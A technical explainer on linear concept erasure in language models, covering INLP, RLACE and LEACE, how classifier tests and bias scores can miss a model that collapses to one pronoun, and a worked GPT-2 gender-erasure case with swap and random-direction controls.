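# Checking the text a language model writes after a concept has been erased

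## What concept erasure changes in a language model

Concept erasure techniques edit a language model so that it no longer represents or uses a chosen concept, such as the gender of the person a sentence is about, the part of speech of a word, or everything the model learned from a series of novels. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives two common reasons for erasing a concept. One is fairness, for instance keeping a classifier from relying on gender or race. The other is interpretability, where researchers remove a concept and observe how the model's behavior changes.

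The running example is a model that continues sentences about women and men. After "My grandmother opened the door and" it usually writes "she", and after "My grandfather opened the door and" it usually writes "he". The text "The nurse opened the door and" doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, so the pronoun depends on associations the model learned in training. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that a model which is repeatedly trained on sentences like "The professor said that he" might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. Someone who dislikes that association may try to erase gender from the model.

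### From tokens to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The text the model writes after the prompt is called the completion.

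The model computes these scores through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer then updates the vector at every position using information from earlier positions. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the last step, in which the model multiplies the final layer's activation by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. After the model has processed the final "and" of the grandmother sentence, the activation at that position must therefore contain whatever makes "she" more probable than "he", and an eraser can act on that activation.

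The decoder can pick the next token in several ways, including sampling and greedy decoding. Suppose that after "My neighbor opened the door and" the model gives "she" a probability of 0.45 and "he" 0.40. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so "he" comes next in about 40% of runs. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token. With this method, the completion begins with "she" every time, so a slight preference in the probabilities looks like a fixed rule in the text.

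Sampling uses pseudo-random numbers, and a number called the seed fixes their sequence. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the same seed reproduces the same completion only if the model, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment also stay the same. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but its output can still vary between runs. The order in which hardware adds rounded numbers can depend on which other requests share the batch, and this can change the last digits of the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces flipped tokens to these small differences, which decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. The effect can be large over long outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of graphics processors and batch sizes. Under greedy decoding at a common 16-bit precision,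 one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations. At 32-bit precision, the variation almost vanished.

### Removing a direction

Most methods for erasing an attribute such as gender treat it as a direction in activation space. A direction d is a vector of length one, and the coordinate of an activation v along d is the dot product v·d. If sentences about women mostly have high coordinates along d and sentences about men mostly have low ones, then d carries information about gender. The standard edit is an affine projection:

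v ← v − ((v − m)·d) d

Here m is a reference point. The edit subtracts from v the component of v − m along d. Since d·d = 1, the new coordinate along d is v·d − (v − m)·d = m·d, which is the same for every activation. The part of v at right angles to d doesn't change.

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, with d = (1, 0) and m = (1, 0). If a sentence about a woman has the activation (3, 2) and a sentence about a man has (−1, 5), the edit changes them to (1, 2) and (1, 5). The first coordinate, which differed by gender, is now the same for both sentences. The edit doesn't change the second coordinate, so any information about gender there remains.

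Some methods set m to zero, while Fabien Roger's experiment on GPT-2, in *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, uses the median coordinate along d. The choice makes no difference to a classifier, because a coordinate that never varies carries no information, but it can matter a good deal for the text the model writes. If typical activations have a coordinate near 40 along d, setting it to zero gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training, while setting it to the median keeps it within the usual range.

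In practice, concept erasure follows the steps in *Usage*, the documentation for the software library CounterGen. The user records activations for each category of text, computes one or more directions from them, and gets back a model that projects its activations whenever it runs.

### The classifier test

After the edit, researchers usually use a classifier to check whether the concept is gone. They run the edited model on sentences labeled "woman" or "man" and record the activations. They then train the classifier on some of these activations and test it on the rest. The classifier is normally linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. It has to be trained after the edit because the projection may have disabled an earlier classifier by design, while a new one can still detect gender along some other direction.

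*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) counts a concept as hidden if no classifier of the chosen type can beat always guessing the most common class. With equal numbers of women and men, always answering "woman" scores 50%, so the erasure passes if the best classifier scores 50%. A classifier score of 20% would mean the erasure had failed, because reversing every answer would give 80%. Scores also vary by chance. On 1,000 held-out sentences the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 52% is no evidence of leftover gender information.

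A concept that a linear classifier can no longer detect may still be detectable by a nonlinear one. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender in word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can combine coordinates in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. This is a serious limitation of the linear test for language models, because the layers above the edit are also nonlinear and may be able to use information that a linear classifier can't find.

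Erasure that passes a test on a whole dataset can also fail on parts of it. For example, gender can be undetectable across all professions together but still detectable among nurses. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is partly unavoidable. When two binary labels are correlated, as profession and gender might be, an eraser that hides gender over the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for profession or leave gender linearly detectable among people who share a profession label.

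### Four ways to choose what to remove

The projection formula leaves open which direction to remove and how many.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations, then projects the activations to remove the direction the classifier uses. It repeats this on the projected activations until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

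*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which trains a classifier and a projection against each other. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to predict the concept better, and adjusts the projection, which can remove only a fixed number of directions, to make that prediction worse. The final projection removes the directions whose removal worsens the predictions even of a classifier that has adapted to it.

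Mean projection removes the direction that runs from one class's average activation to the other's. A single projection makes the two averages identical. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, use zero as the reference point for the projection; "mean" refers to how they find the direction.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) also makes the class averages identical, but it uses the correlations between coordinates to find the edit that changes the activations least.

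INLP and RLACE differ in how much they have to remove to erase a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested both on short biographies processed by BERT, an older language model. Before any edit, a linear classifier recovered the gender of the person described with 99.32% accuracy. Removing one INLP direction lowered this to 98.98%, while removing one RLACE direction lowered it to 52.48%, just under the 53.52% that comes from always guessing the majority gender. Removing 100 INLP directions brought it to 53.21%, but also lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.14% to 71.94%. With RLACE's single direction removed, profession accuracy was 78.86%.

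Haghighatkhah and colleagues argue that INLP needs many rounds because the kind of classifier it commonly uses depends mainly on the points near the border between the classes. The classifier's direction can separate the classes well without reflecting where most of the points lie. Mean projection uses averages, which depend on every point. In their experiments on word vectors, one mean projection was as effective as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. However, a few extreme points can skew an average.

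LEACE comes with the most precise guarantee, which has two parts. The first is that after the edit, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, for a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would incur at that class's average activation. If all the averages are the same, the predictor can do no better than it would by giving one fixed answer for every input. Mean projection also provides this first part of the guarantee.

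Second, among all affine edits that satisfy the condition, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the first coordinate and the concept label are each +1 or −1, independently, and the second coordinate is their sum. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which removes only the label, an average squared change of 1.

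The guarantee applies to loss, so a linear classifier can still have above-chance accuracy. If one class lies at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and the other at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero and the guarantee holds, yet the rule "negative means the first class" is right for four of the six points. Ordinary training to minimize a convex loss won't produce that rule, because predicting a constant gives a loss at least as low. The guarantee also covers only the data that the eraser was fitted on. As He and colleagues note, a fully trained linear classifier performs at chance on that data by construction, so only a test on new data can be informative.

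### Attributes and bodies of knowledge

"Concept erasure" can also mean removing a whole area of knowledge from a model. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes methods that fine-tune a model to unlearn such an area from the kind described so far, which erase attributes from a model's representations. Usable text means something different in the two cases, because almost every sentence about a person involves gender, an attribute that ordinary grammar depends on, while most prompts have nothing to do with a given book series or hazardous field.

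After an attribute has been erased, usable text is still ordinary prose about the same person. It should be grammatical and on topic, and its pronouns should be consistent and not contradict what the text has already settled, as "my grandmother" settles gender. The guarantees above cover none of this. Text that uses the same pronoun for everyone fails this standard, however fluent each sentence is. Similarly, when Ravfogel and colleagues erased "glasses" from photographs of faces, the projection put something like sunglasses on every face. Belrose and colleagues write that applying INLP at several layers of a language model makes its output "collapse into gibberish", because each layer loses so many directions. LEACE does far less damage, but a small change in activations doesn't show that the text is usable, and the same paper lists behavioral tests of the edited models among the work left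 to do.

The target is easier to state for a body of knowledge. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted a model to predict what it would have predicted had it never trained on the Harry Potter books. Penalizing correct predictions on the books doesn't achieve this, because when a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", the penalty damages the model's grasp of "my name is". They instead fine-tuned the model toward generic alternatives, partly by replacing about 1,500 names and expressions with neutral ones, such as "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy". After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 0.22 to zero, and that of "the" had risen from 0.09 to 0.57. When given a sentence to complete about Harry Potter's two best friends, the edited model wrote "a talking cat and a dragon", which is wrong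 about the books but still usable text.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for erasure. The model should lack the knowledge, keep its other abilities, resist attempts to extract the erased knowledge, and write fluently even when a prompt asks about the erased subject. The paper's method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.7%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.5% to 56.6%.

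Fluency alone is a weak test of the text a model writes after erasure. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) collects answers from the model that had unlearned Harry Potter. According to one, no book series of that name exists. According to another, *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* is a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty. Each answer reads well enough on its own, so a reader would notice the contradiction only by comparing them.

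## Why a model that always writes one pronoun passes the classifier test

The classifier test checks only whether the edited activations still differ between sentences about women and sentences about men. If they don't, the model passes, whatever the shared activations are. An edit can give every sentence an activation that leads the model to write "he", and the best classifier will still score 50%, the same as for a model that is equally likely to write "he" or "she" in every sentence.

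### One coordinate, two edits

Suppose that the pronoun depends on a single number, the coordinate c along the gender direction d, and that the model has to choose between "she" and "he". Sentences about women have c = 3, sentences about men have c = 1, and there are equally many of each. The later layers turn c into a probability with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

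P(she) = σ(2(c − 2))

Erasing gender means giving every sentence the same c. Here are two ways to do it, next to the unedited model:

| Edit | c for women | c for men | P(she) for women | P(she) for men | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 100% |
| Set c to the mean, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Set c to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |

After the second edit, the model writes "he" in about 98% of sentences, including those about grandmothers, yet the classifier's score is the same for both edits. Changing the shared value of c from 2 to 0 shifts a linear classifier's weighted sum by the same amount for every sentence, so training moves the threshold to match and every answer stays the same. A neural network can offset the shift in its first layer in the same way, so using a stronger classifier doesn't reveal the difference.

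Belrose and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. Any affine edit has the form v ← Pv + b, where P is a matrix and b is a fixed vector added to every activation. Whether the edited activations pass the linear test depends only on P. The reference point m in the projection formula affects only b, so the test can't show whether m was chosen well. Comparing the average activation before and after the edit would at least reveal a shift, since the average of c stays at 2 under the first edit and drops to 0 under the second.

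### Scores that measure only the gap

It may seem that the fix is to measure the model's probabilities instead of its activations. That is a real improvement, but the most natural score has the same weakness:

gap = P(she | woman) − P(she | man)

The gap is 0.76 for the unedited model and zero after either edit. Because the gap is the difference between the two groups, it is zero for a model that always writes the same pronoun. It is also zero for a model that has stopped writing pronouns.

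In the next table, the model does not have to write "she" or "he", so some probability can go to other words. Each edited model treats women and men identically.

| Edited model | P(she) | P(he) | Gap | P(she) + P(he) | Pronoun entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Always "she" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Always "he" | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
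| No pronouns | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model uses the two pronouns. If q is the share that are "she", the entropy is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always uses the same pronoun.

No single one of these numbers distinguishes all four models. A low P(she) could mean that the model writes "he" or that it writes no pronouns. Entropy flags both constant-pronoun models, but the broken model in the last row has a perfect 1.00, so the total is needed too. Entropy is more useful once "they" is a third option, because P(she) alone doesn't show how the remaining probability divides between "he" and "they". Entropy also has to be computed separately for each prompt. The unedited model in the worked example has an entropy of 0.53 bits on each prompt, but averaging its probabilities over women and men first gives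 an even split and an entropy of 1, which makes a strongly gendered model look balanced.

*Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance* (2022) infers the gender a model associates with a profession from the share P(he) / (P(he) + P(she)). That share is 0.5 for both the balanced model and the one with no pronouns, and the paper excludes the second case by sampling text until the pronoun probabilities exceed a threshold. This is sensible for measuring an association, but it discards how often the edited model fails to reach the threshold, which is important when checking an eraser.

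In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) learn a change to a model's weights that shifts its use of gender. They try 240 settings of that change and keep the one with the highest score. The score multiplies three terms: general language ability, how close the probabilities of female and male words are to each other, and how large those probabilities are in total. The third term excludes what they call "trivial solutions", in which both probabilities fall to nearly zero.

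A regression can separate the gap from the level. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, give a model prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and fit

P(he) − P(she) = a_s·x_s + a_f·x_f + b

Here x_s is how strongly people stereotype the profession as male, and x_f is how male the word is by definition. Both run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The slopes a_s and a_f measure how much the pronoun depends on the profession, so they correspond to the gap. The intercept b is the level, or how much more probable "he" is than "she" when the profession gives no cue.

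The slopes and the intercept can move in opposite directions. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tested their earlier method, DAMA, on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. DAMA projects gender out of the weights of several layers. It lowered the stereotype slope from 0.262 to 0.069 and the factual slope from 0.333 to 0.090, but raised the intercept from 0.082 to 0.144.

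For a word that is female by definition and has no stereotype score (x_f = −1, x_s = 0), the fitted line gives −0.333 + 0.082 = −0.251 before the edit, so "she" is clearly more likely. After the edit, it gives −0.090 + 0.144 = 0.054, so "he" is more likely. The value for a profession with the strongest female stereotype and no factual gender also changes sign, from −0.180 to 0.075. The regression fits only moderately well, so individual prompts will differ from these predictions. Still, the edited model has moved toward writing "he" for nearly everyone, which someone who looked only at the slopes would mistake for a large reduction in bias.

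Counting words is a weaker test than measuring probabilities. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) trains models further on text with the gendered words swapped, then counts the male and female words among the top 20 predictions for the next token. A model can have ten words of each kind on that list and still give "she" a probability of 0.88 and "he" 0.02.

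### What greedy decoding adds

Text can also be lopsided when the probabilities are nearly even, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, however small its lead. A model with P(she) = 0.51 after every prompt writes "she" every time, just like one with P(she) = 0.98.

Erasure makes a model much more likely to write one pronoun every time. In the unedited model, a small general preference for "she" matters only on prompts with no strong cue, because a strong cue produces a difference of 0.88 to 0.12, which is too large for the preference to reverse. Once the edit has removed the effect of the cues, the small preference decides the pronoun in every sentence. An eraser that works almost perfectly, bringing the probability of "she" to 0.51 for everyone, will therefore produce "she" every time under greedy decoding, which looks like complete collapse.

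We can measure how strongly the model prefers one pronoun by reading the probabilities at the pronoun's position, as Limisiewicz and colleagues do, or by sampling. With 100 sampled completions, the standard error is about 5 percentage points when P(she) is near one half, which is easily small enough to distinguish 0.51 from 0.98, though not from 0.55. Sampling at a low temperature brings back some of the problem because it exaggerates differences in probability before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 60 to 40 become about 69 to 31.

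The greedy text is still a defect, because anyone who uses the model with greedy decoding will get "she" every time. But the remedy depends on the probability the model gives "she". At 0.51, the model needs a different decoder or a very small adjustment, whereas at 0.98 the erasure has moved the activations to the wrong place.

### A perfect StereoSet score for a constant pronoun

The same argument applies to a widely used benchmark for bias. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, asked crowdworkers to write sentences with a blank and three ways to fill it. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (meaningless). The benchmark has three scores:

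- The language modeling score, lms, is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one.
- The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
- The combined score, icat, is lms × min(ss, 100 − ss)/50.

The combined score is 100 for an ideal model, 0 for one that always prefers the stereotype (or always the anti-stereotype), and 50 for one that answers at random. The score includes the factor lms because a random model has an ss of 50, the same as an ideal model.

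The same test could be written with pronouns in the blanks. Half the items would be like "The nurse said that ___ was late", where "she" is the stereotype, and half like "The mechanic said that ___ was late", where "he" is. A model that always gives "he" a higher probability than "she" would pick the anti-stereotype for every nurse and the stereotype for every mechanic, so its ss would be 50. If it also gave both pronouns a higher probability than an unrelated word like "fish", its lms would be 100. Its combined score would then be 100, the same as the ideal model's.

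The combined score is perfect for a model that writes "he" for everybody, but can be the worst possible for a model that is only slightly stereotyped. The stereotype score counts any preference, however small, as a full preference. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.51 after "nurse" and "he" a probability of 0.51 after "mechanic" picks the stereotype every time, so ss = 100 and the combined score is 0.

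Whether always writing "he" lowers lms depends on which version of the score a paper uses. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) counts only the option the model chooses. Always choosing "he" therefore gives the maximum lms, and the paper's bias score, which is 1 minus the product of the two parts, is a perfect 0. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, instead give half the credit for preferring the stereotype to the meaningless option and half for preferring the anti-stereotype to it. A model that always writes "he" then gets the maximum only if it still finds "she" more probable than "fish", and a P(she) of 0.02 would normally be enough. If "she" were less probable than "fish" on every item, lms and the combined score would both drop to 50.

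Unlike this imagined version, real StereoSet items have blanks for descriptions such as "soft" and "determined", so a model's choice of pronoun may hardly affect its score. In Limisiewicz and colleagues' 2023 results, DAMA removed nearly all of the pronoun bias from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, reducing the stereotype slope from 0.235 to −0.005 and leaving the intercept near zero. Yet the gender ss, which measures the model's preference for stereotyped descriptions, only fell from 71.9 to 69.3.

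Scores can still cancel out with descriptions. Nadeem and colleagues compute ss for each target term, such as "mother" or "grandfather", then average over terms. A model that always preferred the more feminine description would score near 100 on some terms and near 0 on others, and the average could be 50. Reporting each term's score would reveal this. Even for an unedited combination of models, the scores ranged from 52.8 for "grandfather" to 77.8 for "mother".

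Some evidence suggests that deliberately biased models can do well on the real benchmark. Besides their balanced models, Drechsel and Herbold made one set with a female bias and another with a male bias, and ranked all of them against other debiasing methods on seven base models. On the stereotype score, where a higher rank is better, the female-biased models had an average rank of 0.51, the balanced ones 0.50, the male-biased ones 0.19, and the unedited ones 0.11. On a second measure, which compares the models' internal representations of words and sentences, the male-biased models ranked about the same as the balanced ones, at 0.44 and 0.42. These ranks show that a deliberately biased model can rank well on either measure, though they don't isolate the effect of a constant pronoun.

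The combined score can also rise while the model gets worse at language. Xu and colleagues edited the weights of Llama 3 and brought its gender ss from 72.25 to 49.18, very close to the ideal, but its lms fell from 95.81 to 82.39. By the StereoSet formula, the combined score rises from about 53 to about 81, even though the edited model prefers the meaningless option in roughly 18% of comparisons, up from 4%. Anyone who reports the combined score should also report its two parts.

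Finally, an ss of 50 isn't always desirable. Nadeem and colleagues mention the item "The chef made ___ food", where the ideal model has no preference between "delicious" and "disgusting", but most people would want a language model to have one.

### Does LEACE avoid the problem?

A defender of erasure could argue, with some justification, that setting c to zero is a careless edit that LEACE doesn't make. The linear test doesn't constrain b, but Belrose and colleagues also require the smallest average change, which fixes b at the value that keeps the mean activation unchanged. In the worked example, LEACE sets c to 2, and P(she) is 0.50.

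Small changes that preserve the mean help keep activations in the range that later layers normally receive. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), a projection that doesn't restore the mean or adjust for correlations between coordinates. They used each method to erase part of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B, then measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The unedited model scored 0.69, the LEACE version 1.73 and the SAL version 3.24. SAL did worse than a baseline that uses only the overall frequency of each token, which scored 2.90, even though both methods satisfy the condition for passing the linear test. The comparison can't separate the benefit of preserving the mean from that of adjusting for correlations.

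But preserving the mean activation doesn't preserve the mean output. If women were at c = 5 in the example and men still at c = 1, the unedited model would give "she" a probability of 0.998 for women and 0.12 for men, an average of 0.56. Setting c to its new mean of 3 for everyone would make the probability 0.88 for both groups. The model would go from a nearly even overall split to mostly writing "she", because the logistic function is almost flat around 5 and steep around 2.

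The result also depends on the mix of sentences used to fit the eraser. With the original values of 3 and 1, if nine in ten of those sentences are about men, the mean is 1.2 and the model gives P(she) = 0.17 for everyone. Greedy decoding then writes "he" every time, even though LEACE has worked as specified in both cases.

Any linear function of the erased activations has the same average for women and men. If everything after the edit were linear, the score for "she" minus the score for "he" would therefore have the same average for both groups, and because LEACE preserves the mean, that average would equal the overall average before the edit. But even the last step of a language model, which converts scores to probabilities, isn't linear. Suppose the points in the earlier example of two groups with equal averages are score differences, with 1, 1 and −2 for three sentences about women and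 −1, −1 and 2 for three about men. Then the average P(she) is 0.53 for women and 0.47 for men, and greedy decoding writes "she" in two of the three sentences about women and one of the three about men.

The layers in between can do more than that. Suppose another coordinate, u, is −1 or 1 equally often in sentences about women and always 0 in sentences about men. Its average is zero for both groups, so LEACE doesn't need to change it. A later layer that computes the absolute value of u gets 1 for every sentence about a woman and 0 for every sentence about a man, which recovers gender completely. Later layers could also respond to the edited activations by favoring one pronoun for everyone, and the guarantee doesn't rule out either outcome.

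Belrose and colleagues' results include a mild case of such recovery. They predicted people's professions from BERT's activations and measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between women and men. Erasing gender reduced this difference from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the erased activations raised it back to 0.158. The classifier was linear except for its final step, which produced probabilities, and they note that those probabilities can leak the erased information to a further classifier.

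A small average change at each layer doesn't keep the whole model stable, either. In early experiments that applied LEACE throughout a model, Belrose and colleagues found that activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. SAL never caused this, despite doing more damage on average, because an orthogonal projection can't lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by blending LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal one wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance. The blended edit satisfies the same linear guarantee as the original edit that caused the failures.

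## A worked case: removing gender from GPT-2

In 2022, Fabien Roger tried to remove gender from GPT-2 by projecting out a single direction. OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. The version Roger used has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers, and he edited the activations between layers 23 and 24. He chose the direction with either a plain linear classifier or RLACE, then set the activations' coordinate along that direction to the median.

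Removing the classifier's direction barely changed the model's text. A classifier could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy before the edit, and a newly trained one still reached 90% afterward. Roger called this method INLP, though it is only INLP's first round. He had to remove more than five directions before the model's use of gender suffered. Removing RLACE's single direction lowered a newly trained classifier's accuracy to about 50%, and the model then sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fits.

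Roger also scored the model's pronoun bias on the sentences he had used to find the directions. The maximum is 1 and no bias is 0. His description fits this formula, averaged over sentences:

bias = (P(right) − P(wrong)) / max(P(right), P(wrong))

Here the right pronoun is "she" in a sentence about a woman and "he" in a sentence about a man. The bias was 0.87 before the edit, 0.82 after removing the classifier's direction and 0.73 after removing RLACE's direction. If the right pronoun is the more probable one in every sentence, a bias of 0.87 means the wrong one is on average 13% as probable as the right one, and 0.73 means 27%.

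So RLACE's edit passed the classifier test even though the model still used gender. The test also misses the opposite failure, in which the model always writes the same pronoun. The bias score doesn't detect that failure either, because the scores for women and men cancel out if there are equally many sentences about each.

### Completions matched by seed

Roger sampled three completions from each model for each of three prompts. One prompt is about scientists discovering a herd of unicorns. The other two call someone named Brigitta or Ezra a prick and end with "Yesterday,". He used the same three seeds for every model, so an edited model's text matches the unedited model's until the edit changes a probability enough to change a token. Five of the nine completions were identical to the unedited model's when the classifier's direction was removed, compared with one of nine when RLACE's direction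 was removed.

The unedited model used masculine pronouns for Ezra in all three completions. After RLACE's edit, it did so in two, and the third begins "she and her pals". That completion is as fluent as the others and its pronouns are consistent, so a reader can notice the change only by looking back at the name. For Brigitta, the edited model used "she" in two completions and no pronoun for her in the third. It therefore didn't use the same pronoun for everyone, but three completions per prompt are far too few to show how often it gets the pronoun wrong.

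### Does the edit remove gender or break the model?

Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, suspected that the edit might simply be breaking the model. He argued that breaking a model is easier than editing a concept. Given any ten unrelated prompts, someone with access to the activations could probably find a meaningless direction that disrupts all ten. RLACE searches for the direction whose removal most harms a gender classifier, so it might pick one that the model depends on for many other things. General damage can also lower the bias score, because a damaged model favors the right pronoun less.

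Nanda proposed reversing the direction instead of removing it. With a reference point m, the edit is

v ← v − 2((v − m)·d) d

which changes a coordinate c to 2m − c. In the earlier example, where m is 2, sentences about women go from 3 to 1 and sentences about men from 1 to 3. P(she) becomes 0.12 for women and 0.88 for men. General damage can push the bias toward zero, but it has no reason to push it far below zero. Nor does a constant pronoun, which scores zero. A clearly negative score means that the model writes "he" for women and "she" for men, so the edit must have changed something that carries gender.

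Roger ran this swap test, and also tried doubling the direction's contribution. Compared with 0.87 for the unedited model, the scores were:

| Edit | Classifier's direction | RLACE's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Reverse it | 0.68 | −0.29 |
| Double it | 0.90 | 0.83 |

After the reversal along RLACE's direction, none of the three Ezra completions used "he". Roger judged by eye that the reversal damaged the text no more than the projection did, even though it moves each activation twice as far. This is strong evidence that RLACE's direction encodes gender.

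The swap also helps explain why removal had so little effect. If the bias changed in proportion to the coordinate, removing the direction would lower it to 0.29, halfway between 0.87 and −0.29. It only fell to 0.73. Nanda had suggested that a model has many cues to gender, such as names and clothes, so deleting one may not matter when the answer is obvious. The other cues could still produce the right pronoun when one cue is neutral, but be outweighed when a strong cue indicates the wrong gender.

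The doubling test is less favorable to RLACE. Exaggerating a pure gender signal should raise the bias, as it did with the classifier's direction, but with RLACE's direction the bias fell to 0.83. Roger thought the edit had probably broken too much for the bias to rise.

He also reported that the edited model's text departs from the original later when the subject isn't gender, but his examples support this only weakly. After RLACE's edit, the three unicorn completions departed from the originals after eight, three and five words. Of the six about Brigitta and Ezra, three departed at the first word, two departed after 12 and 17 words, and one never departed.

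Other results supported Nanda's suspicion. When Roger repeated the experiment with the political left and right as the concept, the model edited for gender produced strange text on that subject too. Nanda had also wondered whether the result depended on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and may lead it to store information redundantly. Roger therefore tried GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller model that he thought was trained without dropout. The two methods differed in the same way, but the direction RLACE found had extremely large activations, and removing it harmed the model on every subject.

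The evidence suggests that RLACE's direction in GPT-2 carries gender along with other information the model depends on. The swap shows that the direction carries gender but can't rule out other information being there too.

### Three controls

The exchange between Nanda and Roger points to three controls for any erasure experiment: unrelated prompts, a random direction and a reversal.

Unrelated prompts measure the edit's side effects. They have to be new, since a search can find a direction that looks harmless on the prompts it used. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) quantify side effects in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They run a model on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences with and without an edit and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions, which is zero if the edit changes nothing. They then compare directions at strengths that change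 predictions on the neutral text equally, so a direction can't score better just by disrupting the model more.

Removing a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from removing anything at all. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) compares INLP with the removal of the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Using INLP to erase grammatical dependencies from BERT took 779 projections and lowered its accuracy at predicting words from 94.12% to 8.74%. But 779 random projections lowered it to 4.67%, so the drop gives no evidence that BERT needs dependencies to predict words. Mean projection removed only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.49%, while removing 41 random ones left it at 93.98%.

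Removing one random direction isn't an adequate control for removing RLACE's single direction. One random direction among 1,600 usually accounts for very little of an activation, whereas RLACE's accounted for a lot, so removing the random one changes the activation much less. Roger didn't report a random-direction control for GPT-2. Jiang's *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the classifier's direction, to within 20%. In 32 comparisons, no model lost more than 0.4% of its above-chance accuracy when these directions were removed.

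Edits of equal size may not be equally harmful. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) pushed activations in Gemma and Llama models along directions in which the vectors for the models' output tokens vary either a lot or a little. Pushing along the high-variance directions raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, significantly more. A high-variance concept direction could therefore stand out from a low-variance random one for reasons unrelated to the concept.

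The reversal tests whether behavior changes as expected from the concept. Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP and RLACE papers, pointed out in the discussion of Roger's experiment that he had already done something similar. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT chose "is" or "are" in sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The right choice is "is", because the blank lies outside the clause "the officers love". Ravfogel and his colleagues found eight directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them, and reflected the blank's activation to the inside. If BERT uses these directions as English grammar requires, it should then choose "are" more often, to agree with "officers". This happened only when they edited the middle layers,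 even though every layer contained information about clause boundaries.

### Why the classifier's direction did so little

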